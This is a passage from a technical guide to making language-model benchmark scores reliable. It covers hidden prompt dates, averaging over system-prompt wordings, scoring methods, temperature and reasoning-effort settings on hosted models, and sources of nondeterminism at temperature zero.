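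Testing two models on the same day therefore does not cancel out the date's effect, because the date may raise one model's score and lower the other's. Removing the date does no systematic harm, since every model's accuracy without it stayed within the range the researchers had seen across the year.

### Checking, freezing and saving the prompt

The first step is to look at the full text the model receives. With a downloaded model, the harness can print the input for one question after the template has joined the messages. The evaluator should look for a default system prompt, a date and any instructions the harness has added.

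With a hosted model, the evaluator cannot see the final text the model receives, but can check for a hidden date by sending an empty system prompt, turning off tools and web access, and asking for today's date. A correct answer suggests that the provider is adding the date, but a wrong one does not rule out other hidden text. Changing the user's location in the system prompt moved Llama 3.1 8B's score about as much as changing the date, although the researchers found no provider that inserts a location.

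The next step is to remove the date from the template and leave the rest unchanged, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend. If that is impossible, the evaluator can set one fixed date and report it with the score. The evaluator should choose this date before any scoring, because picking the date with the best result would only reward luck.

If a provider adds the date on its own servers, the evaluator can't keep it fixed. The evaluator can spread the runs over several days so that the score doesn't depend on a single date, and record the time of every request to check later for differences between dates. A single run can contain two dates if it continues past midnight.

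Finally, the evaluator should save the template and the exact system prompt, including spaces and line breaks, because a description such as "standard prompt" is not enough for someone else to repeat the test. It also helps to save the full input for one question from every run and check that the copies are identical. With a hosted model, a change in the number of input tokens for the same question is a warning that something else in the input has changed.

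Fixing the prompt makes runs comparable, but the score still depends on the prompt's wording. Suppose the model in the invented quiz averages 65% with "Answer with one letter" and would average 70% with another prompt. A thousand more runs with the first prompt would make the 65% estimate more precise, but the evaluator still wouldn't know about the 70%. To find out how much the score depends on the wording, the evaluator has to try several prompts and compare or average the results.

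## Varying the system prompt and averaging over the versions

Averaging over several system prompts supports a broader claim than using a single prompt. The evaluator can say that the model gets 65% of the questions right across different wordings of the request for a one-letter answer, not just with one wording. The prompts must all ask for the same thing, and the evaluator should report the spread of the scores as well as their average.

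Averaging over versions of the system prompt suits a general statement about one model, or a comparison of several models, when there is no reason to prefer one wording. A product test still needs the product's own prompt, and in a safety test an average would hide the score of the best prompt.

### Which versions belong in the average

An average is meaningful only if every version measures the same ability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all versions to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This rules out several prompts for the invented quiz that look like harmless variations.

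| Alternative to "Answer with one letter." | What it changes | Include in the average? |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply with a single letter." | Wording | Yes |
| "Give only the letter of the correct option." | Wording | Yes |
| "Reason step by step, then give one letter." | Level of reasoning | No |
| "Write out the correct option in full." | Answer format | No |
| "You are a professor. Answer with one letter." | Role | No |
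| "Lives depend on this. Answer with one letter." | Stakes | No |

Role and stakes are not on Messing's list, but there is evidence for excluding them too. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped with a role and tended to be higher with an emotional appeal or a scenario. An evaluator can still test such prompts, but should report each as a separate condition.

One unsuitable version of the prompt can distort the result. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four versions of the prompt, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Differences between the versions explained 2.7% of the uncertainty in the overall score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off before they gave one. If Messing had counted those answers as wrong, differences between the versions would have explained 70% of the uncertainty.

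The evaluator should check the meaning of each version before seeing any scores. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of decision-making by language models, gives an example. One model reworded 285 test prompts, and two others independently compared each rewording with the original. The researchers dropped any rewording that either checker rejected, which left 262. They also read 50 of the rewordings and found no change in meaning. The selection did not use the tested models' answers, so the researchers could not favour rewordings that gave convenient results.

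### The ReliableEval recipe

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that changing details such as spacing and capital letters could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues tested reworded instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks and found that rewording also changed the models' ranking, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts. PromptEval, a method Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how scores vary over many prompts without running every prompt on every question.

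Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, turned the idea into a recipe with four steps.

1. Choose a margin of error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The researchers suggest a margin of 1 percentage point and a risk of 10%.
2. Define the set of allowed versions. For multiple-choice tests, they varied the wording of the instruction, the order of the options, the labels on the options (such as letters or Roman numerals) and the separators between them.
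3. Find out how many versions to sample. The evaluator runs one reference model on a large number of randomly drawn versions, 100 in the study, and treats the average as the true value. The evaluator then takes many smaller samples from these 100 scores and looks for the smallest sample size at which 95% of the samples have an average within the margin.
4. Draw that many versions at random, run every model on all of them, and report the distribution of scores.

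If s_1 to s_n are a model's scores under n versions, the two main results are:

`mean = (s_1 + ... + s_n) / n`

`variance = ((s_1 − mean)^2 + ... + (s_n − mean)^2) / n`

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the score.

Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so someone could have picked a prompt version to support a preferred ranking. The number of versions needed varied by model and test. Running the models cost $700, including $420 for Llama 3.3 70B, the reference model. A cheaper reference model may be enough, since the number of versions that sufficed for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B also sufficed for the 70B model.

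The third step can make the required number of versions look smaller than it is, because the smaller samples come from the same 100 scores that define the true value. Suppose the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. An average of 62 versions would then be within 1 point of the true mean 95% of the time, but with a pool of only 100, the recipe would give about 39 as the required number. The margin of 0.01 is also far too loose for the variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 4 points is a variance of 0.0016, so even an estimate of zero would be within 0.01 of the true variance.

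Some of the variation the researchers measured had causes other than wording. They ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 and Claude at zero, so GPT-4o's range includes more random variation. On SimpleQA, they also drew a new set of 1,000 questions each time, which alone typically moves the score of a model with 40% accuracy by more than a point. They also allowed a wider range of changes than Messing did, including changing the labels from letters to numbers, which changes the required answer.

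### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, they compared two scoring methods. The conventional method compared the probabilities that a model gave to the different options and ignored any written answer. In the second method, another language model read the written answer and judged whether it matched the answer key.

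On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores that far apart cannot have such a small standard deviation, so the correct figure may be 1.7.)

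Rankings became more stable too. For the four models that the researchers scored both ways, the average correlation between the rankings from two templates (where 1 means the same order) rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA Diamond. On a mathematics benchmark, rules that recognised equivalent answers gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a judge wasn't always necessary.

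Replacing the conventional method with a judge changed what was scored as well as how, because only the judge used a written answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) ran a cleaner test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, scoring the same text in two ways. Five small models averaged between 70% and 90% on ARC-Challenge under four versions of the prompt. A fifth version asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the scores fell to between 10% and 20%. The scoring program read only the first character, so an answer that began with "Looking" counted as wrong even if it ended with the correct letter. Searching the same answers for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 94% of the loss on average.

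Vague prompts also cause scores to vary. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, on MMLU. With ten minimal prompts that did not explain the task, its accuracy averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. With ten prompts that stated the task and the possible answers, it averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. However, the clearer prompts did worse than the minimal ones on a news classification test scored the same way.

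These results explain many of the largest gaps, but wording still affects individual answers. When Hua and colleagues had people mark Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA questions, only 52% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates. The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling is unlikely to explain why results varied on the rest. An average score can barely change even when many individual answers do, as in the Wharton comparison of polite and commanding wordings.

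A judge can also be sensitive to wording. In a direct reply to Hua and colleagues, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judge models on 880 items. Each judge assessed every item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one, so the researchers could subtract the judge's disagreement with itself. Rewording reduced agreement on all four types of task, most of all when the judge rated a summary from 1 to 5. Matching an answer to a key is easier, and a multiple-choice quiz doesn't need a judge if answers can be extracted reliably.

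### Newer models and tests with an answer key

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, may be less sensitive to the system prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. Each model answered with no system prompt, with one that described an expert instructor and a method for solving the questions, and with one that required only a letter as the reply.

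| Model | No system prompt | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any difference was smaller than 2 points, but the results for the two small models were too uncertain to establish this. These prompts differ much more than rewordings do, so the stability is more impressive. The demand for a single letter probably did little harm because the models could still reason before replying. But the score of a model that gets 98% right has little room to change, so the result may not hold for a harder quiz.

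Chance can easily look like a prompt effect in a small test. In Ku's 77-question test, the small Llama model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% under the same three conditions. The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared on the larger set.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who reworded the questions in six multiple-choice tests in *Brittlebench*. The worst of three kinds of rewording lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may be why its score fell more than in Ku's test. Spelling mistakes and similar damage to the text lowered scores more, by 6.49 points for Claude and 9.32 for GPT-5. Such errors matter for predicting how a model handles real users' messages, but an evaluator can keep them out of a system prompt.

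When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude to reason step by step, its average loss on damaged text fell only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Among six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), a single change to the text altered the ranking in 63% of cases, including swaps between models with similar scores. The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

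Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found a similar contrast between averages and individual questions. They reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, none of them a current frontier model, and used deterministic decoding. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored lower on average across the rewordings, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. This may be because the models had seen the original questions in training, or because a few rewordings were faulty, as human reviewers agreed in 92–98% of the pairs they checked.

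Rewording seems to affect more capable models less. In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, every model had similar average accuracy on the original and reworded versions, but the newest models more often solved both versions of a problem. For a strong reasoning model with clear instructions and reliable scoring, rewording the system prompt will probably change the average score by only a point or two. This estimate is tentative because most of these studies reworded the questions or the user's instructions rather than the system prompt. One exception, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), reports only modest changes in a small model's mathematics scores across five rewordings of the system prompt.

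### A new prompt for every trial, or every prompt on every question

Suppose an evaluator can run 1,200 trials on the invented quiz, or 12 per question. The evaluator could draw a new wording of the system prompt at random for every trial. Alternatively, a crossed design gives each of a few wordings to every question, for example three wordings with four trials each. The table shows possible results from a crossed design on four of the questions.

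| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Total right out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 37 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 58 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Questions 37 and 58 have similar totals for different reasons. The model answers question 37 inconsistently with every wording, but it fails question 58 only with wording B. If the model scored zero on nearly every question with wording B, the evaluator would suspect a problem with answer extraction. If every trial used a new wording, only the totals would be informative, and these two questions would look alike.

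Drawing a wording at random from a small pool and recording each draw recovers some of this information, but each wording then gets a different mix of questions. With five equally good wordings and 100 trials for each, chance would typically produce a gap of about 6.7 points between two wordings. In a crossed design, where every wording gets the same questions, the gap would be about 3.9 points with the same number of trials.

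The advantage of random draws is that they cover many more wordings. If the wordings' true averages have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of three wordings will typically be 1.7 points away from the average of the whole pool. With 1,200 separate draws, that error almost disappears. Random draws are therefore a reasonable choice when the evaluator needs only an overall average, not an explanation of it.

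A crossed design needs at least two trials for each combination of question and wording, as in JudgeSense. In the invented quiz, about 15 of the 100 questions would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next even with the same prompt. An evaluator with one run per wording could easily mistake those 15 for questions sensitive to wording.

Models being compared should all get the same wordings, as in ReliableEval. Suppose the evaluator draws three wordings for one model and three others for a second model that is truly 2 points better. With the same standard deviation of 3 points, the difference in wordings would typically shift the gap between their scores by about 2.4 points, enough to hide or reverse the second model's lead. Using the same wordings for both removes any effect that the models share. It doesn't remove the advantage that a particular wording gives to one of them,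 so the evaluator should also check whether the ranking holds under each wording.

### Choosing the best version or reporting only the extremes

A prompt may score best on the test questions by chance. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 20 prompts on three small models, using five random draws of questions from GSM8K and five from MMLU. Even with 200 questions in each draw, no prompt came first in more than three of the five draws. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each draw had a different winner. The set of poor prompts varied less from draw to draw.

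Du and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule for choosing prompts, which lowers a prompt's score if its results vary a lot between draws. They tested each chosen prompt on a draw that was not used to choose it. On GSM8K, the rule raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2% with 50 questions per draw, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% with 100. The rule does not replace the need to keep separate questions for the final score.

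Reporting only the highest score has the same problem as choosing the best prompt. Messing gives a formula for the expected inflation when someone tries K versions that are equally good:

`inflation = E[max(Z_1, ..., Z_K)] × σ`

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and the first factor is the average maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.63 for 12 versions. One run of the invented quiz has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the best score among 12 equally good versions would average about 69.5% and the worst about 60.5%, a 9-point gap due entirely to chance.

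A worst score can still be useful, such as to a company whose customers will phrase their requests in many ways. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 points more with its best. But the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as an evaluator tries more versions, and one scoring failure can produce the lowest score. The evaluator should therefore report the number of versions, the mean and the standard deviation alongside any best or worst score.

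Before averaging, the evaluator should read a few answers from each version and count the answers that the harness could not interpret. If one version has far more of these than the others, the evaluator should fix the answer extraction and rescore the saved answers from all versions. If that version contains an instruction to use a different format, the evaluator should leave it out and say so in the report. Dropping a version only because its score was low would be another way of choosing the best prompt.

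## Setting the temperature, or working with a default that cannot be changed

After choosing a system prompt, the evaluator has to decide how the software draws each token. Evaluators have often set the temperature to zero, but many of the newest hosted models no longer allow this. The first step is to check which settings the provider accepts for the exact model being tested.

### What an evaluator can still set

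Anthropic's newest models run only at a temperature of 1. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. According to the reference for Anthropic's programming library, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 accept a temperature of 1.0 or a top-p of at least 0.99, but only to keep old programs working. Any other value, and any top-k, causes an error. The same page still recommends a temperature near zero for multiple-choice questions, advice that now works only on older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts temperatures other than 1.

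OpenAI's reasoning models have generally not let users set the temperature either. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, temperature and top-p work only when reasoning effort is set to "none". To test several temperatures in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-5.4 because it was the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic that let them change the temperature and leave everything else at its default. The newer GPT-5.5, which they also included in the study, evidently did not allow this.

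Gemini 3 allows other temperatures, but Google strongly recommends the default of 1.0 in its developer guide and warns that lower values can cause loops or worse answers on difficult reasoning tasks. These rules can change with each release, so a rule for one Gemini or GPT model may not apply to the next.

With a downloaded model, the evaluator can choose any value. Developers usually publish recommended settings, and these differ. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, followed the recommendations for most of the open-weight models they tested:

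| Model family | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 |
| gpt-oss | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not stated |
| OLMo 3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | Not stated |

Three of the four families use a temperature of 1, but their sampling is not equally random. Qwen's settings keep only the 20 most probable tokens and then trim that list further, while a top-p of 1.0 removes no tokens. Reporting only the temperature therefore leaves out part of the sampling settings.

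### Settings that a service ignores

OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Sonnet 5. The request still succeeds, so the evaluator doesn't see an error. OpenRouter treats Claude Opus 4.7 the same way. If an evaluator requested a temperature of zero, a harness that saves its own requests would record zero even though the run took place at the default.

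Published work can contain this kind of mistake. Pan and colleagues report a temperature of zero for every model they used through a company's service, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. But Anthropic returns an error for any non-default temperature on Opus 4.8, and OpenRouter ignores the setting on Sonnet 5, so both models almost certainly ran at the default. The difference in temperature probably had little effect on their scores, but nobody could repeat the test as described.

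Leaving a setting out of a request can also cause problems. According to OpenRouter's *Parameters*, the service then fills in its own default, such as 1.0 for temperature. A model whose developer recommends 0.6 could run at 1.0 unless the harness sends the recommended value.

A test can show whether the service applies the temperature setting. The evaluator picks a request with many equally good answers, such as "Name an animal", and sends it 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the answers vary as much at 0 as at 1, the service is probably ignoring the setting. If the model gives the same animal all 40 times, the test is uninformative and the evaluator needs a different request.

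### Why reasoning effort is a different control

Some providers that have removed temperature offer a reasoning effort setting, but it does not replace temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, while effort controls how much it reasons before answering. Lowering the effort does not make each pick less random, although a shorter chain of reasoning contains fewer picks.

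Reasoning can also affect scores far more than temperature does. Pan and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on 1,094 factual questions and found that changing the temperature from 1 to zero moved its main score by 0.18 points, while enabling reasoning raised the same score by 12.89 points. Where a model's reasoning could not be switched off, they compared high effort with low. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 13.99 points from reasoning, but the two smallest Qwen3.5 models in that comparison lost about half a point.

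Evaluators therefore need to set and record the effort level. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels and defaults to high, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. An evaluator who compares the two without setting the effort gives one model more reasoning than the other, and no error message appears. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its main reasoning effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, so a run recorded as low effort before that date may have used the default.

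Reasoning can also break a one-letter quiz. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic counts reasoning tokens toward the reply's token limit. If a harness sets a very low limit because it expects a single letter, the model can use up the limit on reasoning and stop before it answers. Asking for a direct answer in the prompt does not reliably prevent this, because in Anthropic's tests such a line did not stop the model from reasoning at medium effort or above. An unusual number of empty answers suggests this problem, which a higher token limit or a lower effort level can fix.

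### Partial credit and all-or-nothing credit

An evaluator who can set the temperature mainly has to choose between sampling and greedy decoding. With sampling, a model that has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly scores half a point on average over many trials. Greedy decoding, when it works as intended, produces the same answer every time, so the model scores either a full point or nothing on that question.

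On the invented quiz, sampling gives a long-run mean accuracy of 65%. A deterministic run can give any score from 50 to 80, depending on how many of the 30 uncertain questions the model happens to get right. If it gets 22 of them right, the score is 72 every time the evaluator repeats the run.

The structure of the answers affects where the score falls in that range. Suppose the model replies with a single letter and, on each of the 30 uncertain questions, gives the correct letter half the probability and spreads the other half over two or three wrong letters. The correct letter is then always the most probable, so greedy decoding scores 80. If one wrong letter gets the entire other half, the two letters are tied and a tiny numerical difference determines which one is chosen.

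When the model writes out its reasoning first, greedy decoding may not even find the answer that the model is most likely to give. It takes the most probable next token at each step, and the path that starts with the most probable token can lead to a less probable conclusion. Suppose the model begins its reasoning about the planet with the shortest day in one of three ways, and each opening always leads to the same final letter:

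| First word | Probability | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Neptune" | 0.40 | C (wrong) |
| "Jupiter" | 0.35 | B (right) |
| "Gas" | 0.25 | B (right) |

Greedy decoding always starts with "Neptune" and always gets the question wrong. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives the right answer, B, 60% of the time, so a majority vote over many trials would nearly always choose it. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of right answers falls to 54%, because a lower temperature makes the model more likely to start with "Neptune".

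### What happens to accuracy between zero and 1

Despite these differences on single questions, average scores tend to change little between temperatures of 0 and 1. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024), Renze and Guven gave multiple-choice problems to nine models and found no statistically significant effect on accuracy in that range. Those models came before the spread of reasoning models, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

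Pan and colleagues made a newer and cleaner comparison. They ran four open-weight models at both temperatures on all 1,094 questions in their benchmark and kept every other setting fixed. The questions are about obscure facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910. They used a system prompt to tell the model to give every value it remembers, and used another model to judge whether the answer contains all the verified ones. The table gives the percentage of questions with a complete answer.

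| Model | T = 1 | T = 0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 16.00 | 15.81 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.66 | 20.93 | +0.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.67 | 22.49 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.79 | 11.33 | −0.46 |

(The first change differs from the gap between the two scores because of rounding.) The ranking stayed the same, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

An average score can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. Gemma's total fell by five questions, from 129 to 124. Pan and colleagues used a paired test, which depends only on the questions whose result changed. If seven questions had changed, six for the worse and one for the better, the p-value would have been 0.125. All their p-values were at least 0.53. With a net loss of five, a p-value that high is possible only if about 40 or more questions changed, with gains nearly offsetting losses.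 Some of those results would probably also have changed between two runs at a temperature of 1, but they did not report that comparison.

Shefa and colleagues tested more temperatures on a different kind of task. They gave GPT-5.4 13 engineering requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station and asked it whether each requirement had any of several faults, such as ambiguity. Each run produced 117 yes-or-no judgements, which the researchers compared with those of human experts. They did 100 runs at each temperature.

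| Temperature | Median accuracy | Lowest and highest run | Median share of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 58–75% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 56–74% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 58–74% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 59–76% | 37% |
| 1.0 | 66% | 59–74% | 37% |

Accuracy is a weak measure here because only about 26% of the judgements should have been "fault", so a program that never found a fault would score about 74%. The last column is more informative, but it shows no steady trend either. The researchers conclude that temperature has limited influence on this task.

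Shefa and colleagues found that runs varied as much at temperature 0 as at 1. The provider's servers may have caused the variation, but the same pattern would appear if the temperature setting never reached the model. They used OpenRouter and don't describe checking that the setting took effect. The gap between 32% and 40% of faults found is larger than chance would usually produce with 100 runs at each setting, so something may have differed between the batches. Temperature could explain the gap, though an effect that reverses between 0.3 and 0.5 would be odd. The provider's software could also have changed between batches. The study is therefore weaker evidence about temperature than the comparison on open-weight models.

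Both studies used only temperatures between zero and 1, so neither shows that temperature never matters. At very high temperatures, the sampled text becomes nearly random and accuracy collapses. In Pan and colleagues' test, the recommended top-p and top-k settings also removed unlikely tokens for three of the four models, which would reduce the effect of a higher temperature.

### Different questions have different best temperatures

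Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, help to explain the flat averages by looking at individual questions. They tested four models with up to about 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2, and plotted how often the model was right.

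Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. In the first, the model was always right at temperature zero and got worse as the temperature rose. In the second, it was always wrong at zero, improved up to some best temperature and then got worse. Accuracy on each question at temperature zero has to be 0% or 100%, because a fully deterministic model always gives the same answer. Over a whole quiz, gains on one kind of question can therefore offset losses on the other.

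Some questions of the second kind are easy. The model does best on them at a temperature just above zero, where a little randomness is enough to move it off a wrong first choice. It would answer them correctly most of the time at that temperature, but it scores zero on them in a greedy run.

To compare questions, the researchers defined a measure of hardness, where p is the chance of a right answer in one trial:

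`hardness = −1 / ln(1 − p)`

A question's hardness is the number of trials that gives about a 63% chance of at least one right answer. A question with a 50% chance of a right answer on each trial has a hardness of 1.4, and one with a 10% chance has a hardness of 9.5. Harder questions had a narrower range of good temperatures and were less likely to share a good temperature with each other, though both trends were gradual.

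This suggests using several temperatures at once, but the gains were modest. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for pass@k, the score that counts a question if any of k trials is right. The mix beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but much of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature that suited each k. Mixing cannot raise mean accuracy above that of the best single temperature, because the score of a mix is the average of the scores at its temperatures.

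An evaluator who wants to report pass@10 should therefore choose the temperature that gives the best pass@10 on a separate set of questions, rather than reuse the one that gave the best single-trial score.

### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

Greedy decoding often gives different text for identical requests, although in theory it shouldn't. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings meant to remove all randomness. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. They also calculated a best possible score, which counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and a worst possible score, which requires all ten to be right. The gap between the two reached 70%.

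The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, often in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a small difference in the sums can change which one ranks first.

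The order of the additions depends on the hardware and on the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that changes in batch size are the main reason hosted models' answers vary. A server usually gets the same result if it processes exactly the same batch twice, but batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service. An evaluator cannot see or control this, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

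In its demonstration, the company sent one large Qwen3 model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and the other eight as New York City. After a small difference like this, the model continues from different text, and the answers move further apart.

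Longer reasoning gives rounding more chances to change a token. Suppose rounding has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing each token. A five-token answer would then change about once in 2,000 requests, while a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would change 63% of the time, though many of the changed chains would still end with the same letter. Shorter output may explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, when testing how the date affects accuracy, got identical quiz scores from two same-day runs of GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

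Yuan, Li and colleagues studied the effect on reasoning models in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They used greedy decoding and changed only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. This happened with 16-bit calculations. Using 32-bit calculations removed nearly all of the variation, but used more memory and ran more slowly. To save some of that memory, the researchers proposed storing the model's parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation.

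Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem another way, by rewriting the main calculations so that the additions for a request happen in the same order whatever the batch size. This method is called batch-invariant inference. With it, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman request were identical. The method is slower. In a test with Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

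The method takes 60% more computing time, which is acceptable for a quiz of 100 questions. But evaluators can use it only on a server they control, so it does not help with a hosted model unless the provider adopts it. It also does not guarantee the same text on a different type of processor.

### What a seed fixes

A fixed seed makes the software repeat the same random numbers, so a run at a temperature of 1 can be repeatable too. At that temperature, the probabilities for the planet question were 0.67 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.09 for A. The software might choose B when the random number is below 0.67, C when it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and A when it is higher. If a seed's first number is 0.80, the model would then answer C on every run with that seed.

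The seed fixes only the random numbers, not the model's probabilities, which still depend on rounding, hardware and batch size. If a probability shifts slightly, the same random number can select a different token. Google Cloud therefore promises only a best effort to repeat a response when the seed is the same (*Content generation parameters*). It adds that changing the model or settings such as the temperature can change the response even with the same seed.

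If the harness sends the same seed for all ten trials of a question, it may collect ten copies of one trial. If that trial is wrong, the planet question scores zero out of ten, even though the model gets it right 67% of the time. Ten answers that match word for word at a temperature of 1 are a warning sign.

Using one seed for every question is harder to notice. Each request may then begin with the same random number, so chance can push many answers in the same direction. Suppose the model in the invented quiz answers with one letter, and the software assigns the correct letter the lower half of the range on all 30 uncertain questions. If the first random number were 0.30, the model would get all 30 right and score 80. If it were 0.80, the model would get them all wrong and score 50. Real quizzes would be less extreme because the correct letter varies, but lucky and unlucky answers would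 still not average out as they should. The harness should use a different seed for each trial of each question, and save them all.

### Choosing the settings for each aim

| Aim | Sampling | Trials per question |
|---|---|---|
| Typical behaviour | The provider's or developer's default | Several |
| A particular product | The product's own settings | Several |
| Comparing models | Each model's default, reported in full | The same number for each model |
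| A model's best performance | The best settings found on separate tuning questions | As many as the scoring rule needs |
| Finding faults in the harness | Greedy decoding on the evaluator's own machine | One, repeated to check that it matches |

The best way to measure a model's typical behaviour is to repeat the quiz at the default temperature, because most users never change the temperature and can't change it on many hosted models. An evaluator who can't set the temperature can still measure typical behaviour by averaging scores across runs, though they can't remove the variation between runs.

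A score can be repeatable without being accurate. If each of the 30 uncertain questions in the invented quiz is equally likely to come out right or wrong under greedy decoding, the fixed score will typically be 2.7 points away from the long-run mean of 65, as far off as a single sampled run. Averaging ten sampled runs reduces the typical distance to about 0.9 points, but repeating the greedy run ten times doesn't reduce it, because the score is the same each time. The fixed score is the right one only if the product uses greedy decoding on the same questions with the same wording.

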